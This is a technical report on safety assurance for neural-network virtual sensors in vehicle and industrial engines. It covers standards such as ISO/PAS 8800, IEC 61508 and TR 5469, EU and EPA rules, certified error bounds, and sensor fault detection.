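In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. According to Hawkins, developers shall test AI components on their own and in the integrated system, and each test case for a component shall have pass/fail criteria. They shall also verify the AI system to provide evidence that it meets its safety requirements and confidence that it has no unintended functions.

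None of the ISO/PAS 8800 requirements that Hawkins restates mentions formal verification. However, Hawkins uses DeepCert, which provides both test results and formal proofs, as evidence that the sign detector tolerates haze up to half of full strength. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore permits proofs as evidence, but its published requirements do not make them mandatory.

Robust training is optional too. ISO's August 2024 draft lists "robust learning" in an informative annex, which contains no requirements. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation.

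For conventional software, ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of individual software units at ASIL C and D and makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B. The recommendation could apply to the program that runs a neural network, though the software verifiers tested on such programs proved few of them correct.

Skoglund and colleagues doubt that proofs are possible for most kinds of AI, because they believe engineers can neither inspect the model nor use formal methods to check it against its safety requirements. This is too pessimistic for a small ReLU network such as the fuel sensor, because a solver can find its exact worst case around a test point. The doubt is more justified for their battery network, which processes 300 time steps of three readings for each estimate.

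A separate standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), describes how to use formal methods on neural networks. It states that statistics can demonstrate a system's robustness, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 refers readers only to Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series. In practice, the wording of a project's own requirement may matter more than either document. If a requirement must hold for every reading that noise could produce, an independent assessor can reasonably ask how a finite number of tests could show that it does.

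### Monitoring after release

Developers' work under ISO/PAS 8800 continues after the car goes on sale. The clause on operation covers field data, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and retraining followed by renewed validation and approval. Skoglund and colleagues explain that this work is needed because training data describe only the conditions in which they were collected, so developers must keep checking that those conditions still match reality.

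This is difficult for a fuel sensor because customers' cars have no instrument that measures the true injected quantity. The ECU can check whether the readings are still within the range of the training data. In a gasoline engine, it can also record how much it corrects the fuel in response to the exhaust oxygen sensor. If that correction grows over the years, the learned sensor may be drifting, although a worn injector or an air leak could have the same effect. If developers retrain the network, they have to compute a new certified bound because the old one no longer applies.

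### The EU AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets requirements for high-risk AI, but they do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, meaning vehicles of a type that an authority has certified for sale. Under Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024, only a few of its articles apply to high-risk AI in products covered by certain older EU laws, including the type-approval regulations for motor vehicles.

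Articles 107 and 109 of the EU AI Act are among those that apply to vehicles. They amend the type-approval regulations so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain further rules on AI safety components in vehicles. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Manufacturers therefore have to meet them only as far as the Commission writes them into vehicle rules. Some would need adapting, including human oversight, because no person could oversee a sensor that produces a hundred estimates a second.

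Such rules would not cover every learned sensor. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A torque sensor that the ECU relies on to detect unintended acceleration would qualify, but a sensor that only supplies a fuel-consumption display would not.

### Euro 7 and on-board diagnostics

Emission law has a more immediate effect. Euro 7 (Regulation 2024/1257) has applied to new types of cars and vans since 29 November 2026. It requires an on-board monitoring system that detects excessive exhaust emissions while the vehicle is in use and makes this information available outside the vehicle. The regulation specifies what the system must do and leaves the technical details to the Commission's implementing rules. A neural-network estimate could help most during a cold start, when a physical NOx sensor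 gives no reading.

The NOx limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams per kilometre. Suppose a manufacturer compared a learned sensor's estimate directly with this limit. If the sensor read 20% low, the car could emit 100 milligrams per kilometre before the system detected a violation. If it read 20% high, the system would report a violation at a true value of 67 milligrams per kilometre, and the owner of a car that met the limit might have to visit a workshop.

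The estimate must also stay accurate as the car ages. Cars must meet Euro 7 emission limits for 160,000 kilometres or eight years, whichever comes first, and somewhat looser limits for gaseous pollutants up to 200,000 kilometres or ten years. Developers therefore need training and test data from worn engines, or evidence that wear does not affect the estimate.

On-board diagnostics are meant to detect failed components. Under the Euro 6 rules, a diesel car must switch on its warning light when a fault raises NOx above 140 milligrams per kilometre, but it does not have to measure its NOx emissions. Manufacturers fit deliberately worn or defective parts in a test vehicle and show that the diagnostics respond.

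When a learned sensor supplies the reference value for a plausibility check, a certified bound on its error helps engineers set the alarm threshold. If the estimate is always within 20% of the true value and a healthy NOx sensor is always within 10%, the two can differ by at most 30% of the true value, so a larger gap proves that something is wrong. Without a bound, engineers have to choose the threshold from test data and accept some risk of false alarms.

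The diagnostics must also monitor the physical sensors that affect emissions, at least for broken circuits. A learned sensor has no circuit, so the ECU can only check the sensors that feed the network. If those sensors work but the network's output is wrong, a circuit check will not detect the error.

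## What do the rules for industrial engines and turbines require?

Industrial engines fall under several sets of rules, none of which requires proof of how large a learned sensor's error can be. IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, advises against one use of artificial intelligence above SIL 1 and offers little other guidance on it. A new edition is due in 2027. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an outside assessment of safety components that keep learning in use, but probably not of networks with fixed weights. In the United States, plant operators can report predicted emissions instead of measured ones if the predictions pass statistical tests.

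### Separate systems for control and protection

The applicable safety standard depends on where the engine runs. A presentation from the International Society of Automation, ISA (2024), assigns IEC 61511 to process plants such as refineries, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 to manufacturing machinery, and IEC 61508 to the development of products such as safety controllers. Ships follow international conventions and the rules of classification societies, which inspect and certify them. The SOLAS convention on safety at sea, for example, requires propulsion engines to shut off automatically after failures such as a loss of lubricating oil. It also lets authorities permit an override, which makes sense because losing propulsion in a narrow channel may be more dangerous than damaging the engine.

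Industrial plants usually separate control from protection more strictly than cars do. On a generator set, a governor adjusts the fuel to hold the speed steady, while an overspeed trip with its own sensor cuts off the fuel if the speed rises too far. In a car, the ECU's normal functions and its torque monitor usually share a processor.

### How IEC 61508 sets a target

Engineers who apply IEC 61508 first estimate how often a hazard would occur without protection, then decide how often they can tolerate it. Suppose a turbine's speed control would allow a destructive overspeed once in ten years, and the operator can tolerate one in 1,000 years. The overspeed trip has to reduce the risk by a factor of 100, so it may fail on at most one demand in 100, which is the limit for SIL 2. For functions that work continuously, the standard instead limits the rate of dangerous failures, from one per 100,000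 hours at SIL 1 to one per 100 million hours at SIL 4.

A learned sensor in the governor can change how often the trip has to act, even though it is not part of the trip. If the sensor's errors caused an overspeed that required the trip to act every year instead of every ten years, the same SIL 2 trip would allow a destructive overspeed once in 100 years. The operator would then need a SIL 3 trip or a better sensor.

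IEC 61508 also limits how reliable engineers may assume an ordinary control system is. Unless they develop it as a safety system, they cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. A certified bound on a sensor's error could help show that the governor's rate is no higher than this, but it could not justify a lower figure unless engineers developed the whole control system to the standard.

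### Artificial intelligence in the 2010 edition

The software part of IEC 61508 covers all software in a safety-related system and software used to develop one, according to iTeh Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). It lists techniques for each SIL and grades them from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". An engineer's summary, Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, gives these grades for AI:

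| Integrity level | Grade for artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | No recommendation for or against |
| SIL 2 | Not recommended |
| SIL 3 | Not recommended |
| SIL 4 | Not recommended |

"Not recommended" falls short of a ban. Developers may still use the technique if they justify it during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

The entry is also narrower than the summary suggests, because it concerns software that uses AI to respond to a fault. Its full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it belongs to a list of design features for coping with faults, alongside error-detecting codes and backup versions of a program. A network that estimates exhaust temperature in normal operation isn't responding to a fault, so the entry does not settle whether a safety function may use such a network. An assessor could still treat the entry as a warning, and the developer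 would have to show that the remaining software requirements make sense for a list of trained weights.

### Three uses of AI around a safety function

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on this problem, in January 2024, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A technical report gives information and sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product to it.

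TR 5469 covers three uses of AI:

- AI can work inside a safety function, for example in a trip that acts on an estimated temperature.
- A conventional safety function can protect equipment that AI controls, as an overspeed trip protects an engine with a learned sensor in its governor.
- Engineers can use AI as a tool for developing a safety function.

For the second use, TR 5469 describes a supervisor that limits the AI's commands to a safe range. If the range is too narrow, the AI merely imitates the supervisor and brings no benefit. A fixed range can also be unsafe for a machine that responds slowly. A turbine that suddenly loses its electrical load keeps accelerating for a moment after the fuel valve closes, so the supervisor has to act while the speed is still acceptable. It therefore has to check both that the machine is safe now and that it can still reach a safe state.

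### Where a learned engine sensor fits

TR 5469 sorts applications by usage level, according to how closely the AI is involved in safety. The examples in the right-hand column apply these levels to engines:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make automatic decisions | An estimated blade temperature shuts down a turbine |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no automatic decisions | An estimate helps to diagnose the shutdown system's temperature sensor |
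| B1, B2 | Used only during development | A network helps engineers to calibrate the shutdown limits |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An estimated fuel quantity feeds the governor |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | Estimated NOx goes only to a data recorder |

Most learned sensors in engine control would be at level C, because their errors can change how often the protection has to act. TR 5469 gives this kind of effect as an example of level C. Level D requires separation as well as a harmless purpose. If the NOx estimate runs on the same processor as the trip, the developer has to show that it cannot overwrite the trip's memory or delay the trip before assigning the estimate level D.

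The technology itself belongs to one of three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology entirely under existing safety standards. For class II, those standards leave gaps that developers can fill with additional methods. For class III, TR 5469 identifies no methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently, so it offers no way to use such technology at levels A to C.

Parts of one sensor can belong to different classes. The code that multiplies and adds the weights is ordinary software and belongs to class I. A complex network is more likely to be in class II or III, because people cannot understand its weights. TR 5469 allows engineers to treat a learned model as class I if they can extract and validate the knowledge in it. Exact verification around measured points does not extract that knowledge, so class II is the most defensible choice for the fuel-injection sensor.

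TR 5469 allows a system to keep learning in operation only at level D, where the AI cannot affect safety. At levels A to C, learning has to end before the product goes into service, so a fuel sensor's weights must stay fixed even as the injector wears.

### The three-stage principle

For technology that existing standards do not fully cover, TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from people, and processing inputs into outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they need, break them down into specific topics, select methods for each topic and set acceptance criteria. They then combine the criteria in an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

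One of its worked examples is a warehouse robot that estimates distances from camera images and stops if something is too close. The network is at level A1 and in class II. Robustness matters when the robot acquires images and when it processes them. To make the output verifiable, developers have to define what counts as a correct answer, what range of inputs to evaluate and when they have tested enough.

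The same procedure works for the learned fuel sensor that may read at most 13% low. Developers could require calibration records for the laboratory instrument and a noise limit for every input in the data stage, and data from worn injectors and a separate test set in the learning stage. In the output stage, they could require a certified bound of 13% on low readings around every test point and evidence about the conditions between those points.

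TR 5469 only partly supports such a bound. It lists robust training as one way to make a network more reliable, and mentions formal guarantees that an output will not change. It also says that such guarantees are hard to scale to large networks, and that a formal proof of a whole AI application is hardly possible because its code is so large. Scaling is a minor problem for a network with about a thousand weights. The difficulty of proving the whole application is more serious, because proving the generated program correct is harder than proving a property of the network's formula.

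### The next edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning the technical report into a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI describes a joint working group with members from the committees for AI and functional safety. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to the project record in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 will contain application examples. The comment and voting period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). A committee draft is an early version that national bodies can still change substantially.

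IEC 61508 is due to refer to this series. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists a clarification of how the third edition applies to AI among the main changes. In the draft scope published by BSI, the standard covers class I software by itself and class II software together with TS 22440. BSI's draft scope for the software part lists all three classes but is unclear about classes II and III.

If the final text keeps this approach, a learned sensor's class will matter more than the 2010 edition's general entry on AI. A developer of a class II sensor would have a recognised way to comply, but would need both documents.

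The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to completion. *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, from Albania's standards body DPS, lists the hardware part as registered for formal approval on 29 May 2026, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting. *Standards Development*, from the industry group The 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. If TS 22440 takes longer, the new edition will refer developers of class II sensors to unfinished requirements.

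### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers most machines sold in the EU, including generator sets, but excludes seagoing ships and the machinery on board. Software alone can be a safety component if it performs a safety function, its manufacturer sells it separately and its failure endangers people. A learned sensor that only helps a governor save fuel would not qualify as a safety component.

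Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but for six categories in Part A of Annex I they must involve a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another is machinery with built-in systems that behave this way, and the notified body assesses only those systems.

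The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a network frozen after training falls into these categories. It probably does not. Under the safety requirements, manufacturers must consider hazards that could arise as a machine's behaviour evolves after its sale, which makes sense only for systems that change in use. The drafting history also supports this reading, since the European Commission's 2021 proposal would have covered AI systems with safety functions in general, and legislators replaced that wording with the narrower phrase.

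An assessor could argue for a stricter reading because a network's behaviour evolves during training, even if it is fixed afterwards. The case is also less clear for a manufacturer that regularly retrains a sensor on field data and sends new weights to machines in service. That manufacturer would be wise to consult a notified body before selling the product.

A frozen network still has to meet the general requirements. For example, a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer has to show this for a learned sensor, as for any other part of the controls.

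### A regime that accepts predictions

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows operators of stationary plants, such as gas turbines and boilers, to show that they meet emission limits by predicting their emissions instead of measuring them with a permanent analyser. The 1993 patent filings on learned emission monitors had proposed this approach. EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2023) sets the conditions for predictive emission monitoring systems installed after 24 April 2009 under several federal air-pollution programmes.

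The model may be a physical formula, a regression or a neural network. Operators who use a physical model must explain its assumptions. Those who fit a model to data must make the training data available, but they do not have to explain individual weights.

A system normally needs at least three input variables, and operators must ask the EPA for permission to use fewer. The specification contains no explanation for this minimum, but several inputs make it easier to notice when one disagrees with the rest.

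Operators must also define an operating envelope, the minimum and maximum of each input. Predictions from inputs outside it do not count as valid data. If the development data do not support the envelope, it shrinks to the range covered in the certification test. The approval covers only fuels and other operating conditions that the operator has evaluated.

This envelope is a useful but crude definition of the operating range. A turbine could run at a permitted load and a permitted air temperature even though the training data never included that combination. TR 5469 warns that simple input limits are unlikely to reveal such gaps, especially when there are many inputs.

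A sensor evaluation system must check every input at least once a day. It can compare duplicate sensors, predict one reading from the others or check readings against a reference value. Operators need prior approval to replace a failed sensor's reading with one the system calculates. They must repeat the full accuracy test if they replace an important sensor and the new one gives a different output.

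### The relative accuracy test

To certify a system, testers measure the exhaust with a reference method and compare the results with its predictions. They test at low load (up to 50% of the maximum), middle load and high load (at least 80%). A typical run lasts at least 21 minutes. A system that only reports when emissions exceed a threshold needs nine runs in total, while one that continuously demonstrates compliance needs nine at each load.

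For each run, the testers calculate the difference d between the reference value and the prediction. Over n runs, with an average difference d̄ and a standard deviation S_d, the relative accuracy is

relative accuracy = (|d̄| + t · S_d / √n) / average reference value

The second term in the brackets, called the confidence coefficient, allows for chance in a small sample. The factor t comes from a statistical table and is 2.306 for nine runs. A lower result is better:

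| Emission level | Limit |
|---|---|
| Above 100 parts per million (ppm) | Relative accuracy of 10% |
| 10 to 100 ppm | Relative accuracy of 20% |
| Below 10 ppm | Average difference of 2 ppm |

Suppose nine runs on a gas engine at middle load give an average NOx reading of 150 ppm, and the differences are 2, 8, 5, −1, 9, 4, 11, 3 and 4 ppm. Their average is 5 ppm and their standard deviation is 3.74 ppm. The confidence coefficient is 2.306 × 3.74 / 3 = 2.88 ppm, so

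relative accuracy = (5 + 2.88) / 150 = 5.3%

The system passes at this level. If average emissions are below half the legal limit, the testers divide by the legal limit instead. With a limit of 400 ppm, the same differences would give 2.0%, so a plant with low emissions can pass with larger relative errors.

Systems that continuously demonstrate compliance have to pass further tests. One is a test for bias at middle load. In the example, the average difference of 5 ppm exceeds the confidence coefficient, so the system reads low by more than chance would explain. The operator must multiply future predictions by a correction factor, here 150/145, or about 1.03. Another test, done at each level, is whether the predictions scatter differently from the measurements. The correlation between predictions and measurements over all levels must also be at least 0.8, which means a straight line through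 the data may explain as little as 64% of the variation.

### Recurring audits

In three of the first four quarters after certification, operators audit the system by comparing at least three half-hour averages with a portable analyser or the reference method. Above 100 ppm, the average difference may be at most 10%. In the remaining quarter, they repeat the relative accuracy test with at least nine runs at the normal operating level. After a full year without a failure, a single mid-year audit can replace the three quarterly audits until the system next fails.

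If a system fails an audit, or if ageing or a modification could significantly change the emissions, the operator must recertify it within 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever comes first.

These audits check whether the sensor still matches the machine after a year of wear, which a certified bound does not establish. They are practical because a stack has room for an analyser. But the minimum programme involves less than eight hours of comparison a year, under 0.1% of continuous operation.

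### A confident average and a proved maximum

The relative accuracy test limits the average error across runs. In the example, that average is probably no more than 7.9 ppm over similar runs, but individual runs can be further off. If eight runs in a yearly test matched perfectly, the ninth could differ by 27% of the average emissions and the system would still meet the 10% limit. Operators who perform extra runs may also exclude up to three results, but must still report them.

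A certified bound limits the largest error instead. The two kinds of evidence compare as follows:

| | Relative accuracy test | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity limited | Average error over runs of 21 minutes or more | Largest error of a single estimate |
| Coverage | Conditions similar to the tested runs | Every reading in the perturbation set |
| Strength of the conclusion | Statistical confidence | Proof, if the assumptions hold |
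| Ageing and drift | Repeated audits can reveal them | Covered only if the perturbation set includes their effects |

The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 similarly explains that statistical evaluation gives only a confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper bound, and that even this depends on the test data resembling the data in use. It suggests including rare but harmful events in the test data more often than they occur in practice. The EPA's load levels do not give such events extra weight, so the test could miss a fault that appears only during starts or sudden load changes.

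A sensor can have a small average error but a large worst-case error, as the fuel-injection sensor shows. Its published errors for each part of the fuel range suggest an average absolute error of about 4% of the average fuel quantity for the standard network and 8% to 9% for the robust one. Both would probably pass a 10% test over the whole range, although the standard network's average worst-case error is nearly three times the robust network's.

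### Why an approved emission monitor may be unsafe for control

Long averages can hide errors that matter to a controller. Suppose a NOx prediction alternates every ten seconds between 30% too low and 30% too high. Over a 21-minute run the errors almost cancel, and the monthly emission report would be accurate. But a controller that used the prediction to adjust the fuel every second would respond to each error.

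Operators can also discard bad data from a report later, but a controller will already have acted on them. If an input sensor fails just after its daily check, nearly 24 hours can pass before the next one, and in that time each cylinder of a four-stroke engine running at 1,500 revolutions per minute fires about a million times. When the inputs leave the operating envelope, a reporting system can mark its prediction as invalid, but a controller needs a safe value or a safe reaction immediately.

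The harmful direction of an error can also differ between reporting and control. For an emission report, the serious error is a prediction that is too low, and the EPA's bias correction raises such predictions. Many gas turbines limit NOx by burning a lean mixture, and the flame goes out if the mixture becomes too lean. If a controller used the prediction to hold NOx at a target, a prediction that was too high would make it lean the mixture further. Emissions would then be lower than reported, but the flame would be closer to going out.

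## What does a proof contribute to the safety case, and what must other evidence supply?

In a safety case, a certified bound supports only the claim that the network's error around each measured point stays below a limit as long as the readings stay within the assumed noise. Engineers need other evidence that the readings are that accurate, that the engine still behaves as it did on the test bench, and that the laboratory measured the true values correctly. When one of these assumptions fails, the error can be large. In one set of engine tests, a fault more severe than those in the training data made a network overestimate NOx by more than 30%.

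### A safety case for an imagined fuel sensor

The numbers in the following example are invented. A learned sensor estimates the fuel injected into each cylinder of a diesel car. Its network has 32 hidden units and receives a series of fuel-pressure readings and the injector's opening time.

The safety goal is that the car must not accelerate noticeably harder than the driver requests. In trials, the developers find that drivers cope with up to 15% extra torque, which in a diesel takes about 15% extra fuel. The sensor may then read at most 13% low, as in the earlier example for road vehicles.

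The developers then define the operating range in which this limit must hold. It covers engine speeds of 700 to 4,500 revolutions per minute, 10 to 60 mg of fuel per injection, approved diesel fuels, and injectors with up to 160,000 km of use. Below 10 mg, where relative errors are largest, the ECU uses a conventional injector map instead. The developers assume noise of up to 2% in every pressure reading, in any pattern.

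Several errors can make the estimate too low at the same time, so the developers divide the 13% among them:

| Cause of a low estimate | Allowance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Network error at a measured point, with up to 2% noise | 6.0% | Certified bound |
| Change in the true quantity between measured points | 2.0% | Closely spaced bench measurements, injector physics |
| Rounding in the ECU | 0.2% | Analysis of the generated code |
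| Error of the laboratory instrument | 1.0% | Calibration records |
| Injector wear between recalibrations | 1.5% | Bench tests of worn injectors, fleet data |
| Differences between approved fuels | 1.5% | Bench tests with the lightest and densest fuels |
| Total | 12.2% | |

Adding the allowances is slightly cautious, because successive errors of 6% and 2% leave 0.94 × 0.98 = 92.12% of the true value, while addition gives 92%. The total leaves a reserve of 0.8 points.

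The proof supports only the first row, and that row is valid only if pressure errors do not exceed 2% and the engine is running in conditions that the bench tests covered. No allowance accounts for a breach of either condition, so the ECU has to check both during driving and switch to another estimate when either fails.

Suppose that 3 of the 6 points are ordinary network error and the other 3 come from the 2% noise. If the pressure sensor drifts by 5% and the network responds linearly, the sensor's share of the error grows from 3 points to 7.5. The estimate can then be 16.7% low in total, and the engine can receive up to 20% too much fuel, which violates the car's safety goal even though the proof is correct.

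The hypothetical network performs better than the published one. The worst-case error of the robust network that Wong and colleagues trained averaged about 17% for quantities between 0.2 and 0.4 of the maximum, so that network would probably not meet this budget in that range.

The test data also need a safeguard. In Hawkins's traffic-sign example, people who did not help develop the model create the verification data. They add cases at the limits of the operating conditions and combinations that experts consider difficult, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in poor light. For the fuel sensor, a separate team could choose cases with hot fuel, a worn injector and a sudden change in load.

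### Range and plausibility checks

The simplest checks use one signal at a time. The ECU rejects a fuel pressure below zero or above the pump's maximum, a jump that the pump could not produce, and a reading that stays exactly constant while the engine runs. It can also test the sensor before the engine starts, when the pressure has fallen to nearly zero. That test reveals an offset but not an error in scale, because a sensor that reads 5% low at every pressure still reads zero when the pressure is zero.

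Detecting sensor errors within the valid range requires comparing the signal with others. *A Method for Fault Detection and Diagnostics in Ventilation Units* describes how urban water networks test each signal individually before checking whether neighbouring sensors agree. In *A novel methodology for marine dual fuel engines sensors diagnostics*, Stoumpos and Theotokatos (2021) applied a similar idea to an 8,775 kW ship engine, training neural networks to predict a healthy engine's readings and comparing these with the actual readings. In simulation, the system detected faulty speed and boost-pressure sensors and corrected their values. The study did not include mechanical faults, so it does not show whether the system would mistake a worn turbocharger for a faulty pressure sensor.

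Feedback can hide a drifting sensor. In the University of Bologna doctoral thesis *Data-Driven Approaches for Enhanced On-Board Fault Diagnosis and Emissions Monitoring*, Canè (2025) made a diesel engine's air-flow sensor read up to 15% high or low on a test bench. The sensor's output hardly changed, because the ECU adjusted the real air flow until the faulty reading matched its target. A check on the air-flow signal alone would therefore have missed the drift. The drift also changed other measurements, such as the air temperatures before and after the intake cooler, where it could be seen.

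These checks determine how much noise the proof has to cover. If the ECU can detect only pressure errors above 4%, a sensor can read 3% low for years without an alarm, and a bound for 2% noise does not apply. The perturbation set must therefore be at least as large as the biggest error the checks can miss. Developers can meet this condition by enlarging the set, which usually gives a worse bound, or by improving the checks.

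Detecting a fault also takes time. If the ECU takes half a second to confirm one, the developers have to show that drivers can cope with the larger error for that long, or rely on an independent torque monitor to limit the error.

### What sensor faults do to a network

In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should judge virtual sensors by their behaviour under sensor faults as well as their normal accuracy. Their nine data sets include battery charge, tyre temperature and the sideways speed of racing cars, but no engine data. In each test they disturbed one input with one of ten faults, such as an offset, a drift or a stuck reading, at one of twenty levels of severity. The strongest offset was three times the input's normal standard deviation.

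Across the data sets, faults raised the average error of six ordinary models to between 1.3 and 2.1 times its normal value. The convolutional network, which had the best normal accuracy, was affected most. Models built from decision trees were among the least affected, even without special training. Stuck readings were the most harmful fault on average.

Every model had at least one fault that made it no better than always guessing the average. For tyre temperature, four of the six reached this point at the lowest severity. A stuck sensor is a more likely cause than an offset, because the offset at that level is only 0.15 standard deviations, while a stuck sensor already gives a constant value near its average.

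Brandt and colleagues also tried three kinds of protective training on one of the networks. All three reduced the relative effect of faults but increased the average normal error across the data sets. The fuel-injection study found the same trade-off with certified training.

A reliable fault detector can limit the error caused by a failed sensor. Brandt and colleagues replaced the faulty input with its average from the training data and used a network trained with randomly missing inputs. The fault then raised the network's error by only about 3% above its normal level, but for tyre temperature that normal level was about 23% higher than the unprotected version's. The test also assumed that the detector always identifies the failed sensor correctly.

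### Finding the faulty sensor by data reconciliation

Data reconciliation uses physical laws to compare many sensors at once. Suppose three meters measure the same flow and read 10.0, 10.8 and 10.1 litres per minute, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best common value is their average, 10.3. The test statistic adds up the squared deviations from the reconciled values x̂ᵢ, each measured in standard deviations:

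G = Σ ((yᵢ − x̂ᵢ)/σᵢ)²

Here G is (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04)/0.04 = 9.5. With three measurements of one unknown, two are surplus, so by the chi-square distribution G would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time if the meters were healthy. Since 9.5 is above this threshold, the test raises an alarm. To find the faulty meter, the program removes each one in turn and recalculates G. Without the second meter, G drops to 0.1, below the new threshold of 3.84. Without the first or third, it stays above 6, so the second meter is probably faulty.

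Rosbo and Jul-Rasmussen (2026), in *Reliable Emission monitoring with WS.PEMS*, applied this method to a gas turbine of about 25 MW. They work for the company that sells the system. Their model links 14 measurements through equations for mass, energy and pressure. They added the typical behaviour of the compressor and turbines as approximate constraints, because standard instruments sometimes do not supply enough information for a check. This gave six surplus pieces of information and a threshold of 12.59. In healthy operation, G was 8.54, which is below the threshold.

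They then added artificial errors to real data. The smallest error that triggers an alarm depends strongly on the sensor:

| Measurement | Average | Standard deviation | Error needed for an alarm | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure after the compressor | 20.47 bar | 0.37 bar | about 2 standard deviations | 4% |
| Temperature after the compressor | 740 K | 4.4 K | about 3.5 | 2% |
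| Fuel flow | 1.50 kg/s | 0.04 kg/s | about 11 | 29% |

The differences come from redundancy, or how well the other sensors can predict a reading. Rosbo and Jul-Rasmussen express it as a number r, which is about 1 for the pressure, 0.33 for the temperature and 0.03 for the fuel flow. An error of b standard deviations raises G by roughly r·b². G must rise by 12.59 − 8.54 = 4.05 to trigger the alarm, so b must be about √(4.05/r). This gives 2.0, 3.5 and 11.6, close to the reported values. A better search program cannot change these limits, but another independent fuel meter would lower the one for fuel flow.

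An alarm does not identify the faulty sensor. Choosing the sensor with the largest deviation was correct in 69% of cases. Removing each sensor in turn raised accuracy to 80% but increased the time from 80 to 250 milliseconds. A faster variant that removes the most suspicious sensors first reached 77% in 93 milliseconds.

These percentages count only the cases in which the method flagged a sensor. The talk does not give the number of missed errors, but its published rates are all consistent with 131 trials per method, with 35 alarms and 28 correct identifications for the best method. If so, the best method identified only about a fifth of the artificial errors. The trials probably included errors too small to detect and sensors that the model cannot check.

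After the program removed a faulty pressure sensor, the NOx and carbon monoxide estimates recovered, but the methane estimate still followed the error.

False alarms are another problem. If a healthy turbine exceeds the threshold in 5% of checks and the system checks every minute, the system raises 72 false alarms a day. Operators can wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but that delays the response to a real fault.

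A learned sensor that used this turbine's fuel flow as an input would need a certified bound that holds for fuel-flow errors of up to 29%, because smaller errors would go undetected. That bound would probably be too loose to be useful.

### Faults missing from the training data

A network can also be wrong when every physical sensor works, if the engine has changed in a way the training data do not cover. Canè tested this for NOx. The ECU already had a NOx model, and a small network multiplied that model's estimate by a correction factor. Canè ran the engine through one driving cycle nine times, once in normal condition and eight times with a deliberate fault. The faults were air-flow sensor drift, clogged valves in the system that returns exhaust gas to the intake, and a clogged bypass of the exhaust-gas cooler. Canè trained the network on some sections of the cycle and tested it on others.

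With all the faults in the training data, the network's total NOx was at most 7% off. The worst case was an air-flow sensor reading 15% high, for which the ECU's own model was nearly 50% off. Canè then left some severities out:

| Faults in the training data | Fault in the test | Error in total NOx |
|---|---|---|
| Only the milder version | More severe valve clogging | More than 30% too high |
| Only the severe version | Milder valve clogging | Less than 2% |
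| Only the severe version | Air-flow sensor reading 7.5% high | Larger than the error of the ECU's own model |

Training on the severe fault was enough for the valve but not for the air-flow sensor. Developers therefore cannot assume that a network that has learned a severe fault will cope with a mild one. The tests included new severities of fault but no new types, and Canè leaves unknown faults to future work. The tests also used only one engine and one driving cycle, so an unfamiliar fault on another engine could produce larger errors.

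Canè also trained networks to identify the fault. One, which used the differences between measured values and the ECU's predictions, was the better of two methods in simulation but the worse on the real engine. It was 92.9% accurate on a held-out part of the training data but only 61.9% accurate on the separate test sections, probably because the readings were a tenth of a second apart, so the held-out data contained near-copies of the training data. A safety case should therefore use test data from separate drives, and preferably from separate engines.

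A certified bound around the training points would not have prevented these errors, because the network may respond smoothly to small changes in its readings and still have learned a relationship that no longer holds in the faulty engine.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An ECU can reject the network's output when the network's inputs differ from the training data. Minimum and maximum limits for each input, like those in the EPA's operating envelope, miss unusual combinations of values that are each within their limits.

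The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account. For two inputs x and y, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and a correlation of ρ, its square is

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose fuel pressure and engine load have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, D is 1.5, which is unremarkable. If pressure is 1.5 standard deviations above average and load is 1.5 below, D is 6.7. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the training data contained almost no similar combinations.

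This distance works best if the training data form one compact cluster. If they form two, one for idling and one for motorway driving, an input in the empty space between them can have a small distance even though it is unlike any of the training data. A program can instead measure the distance to the nearest training point, which needs more memory and computing time.

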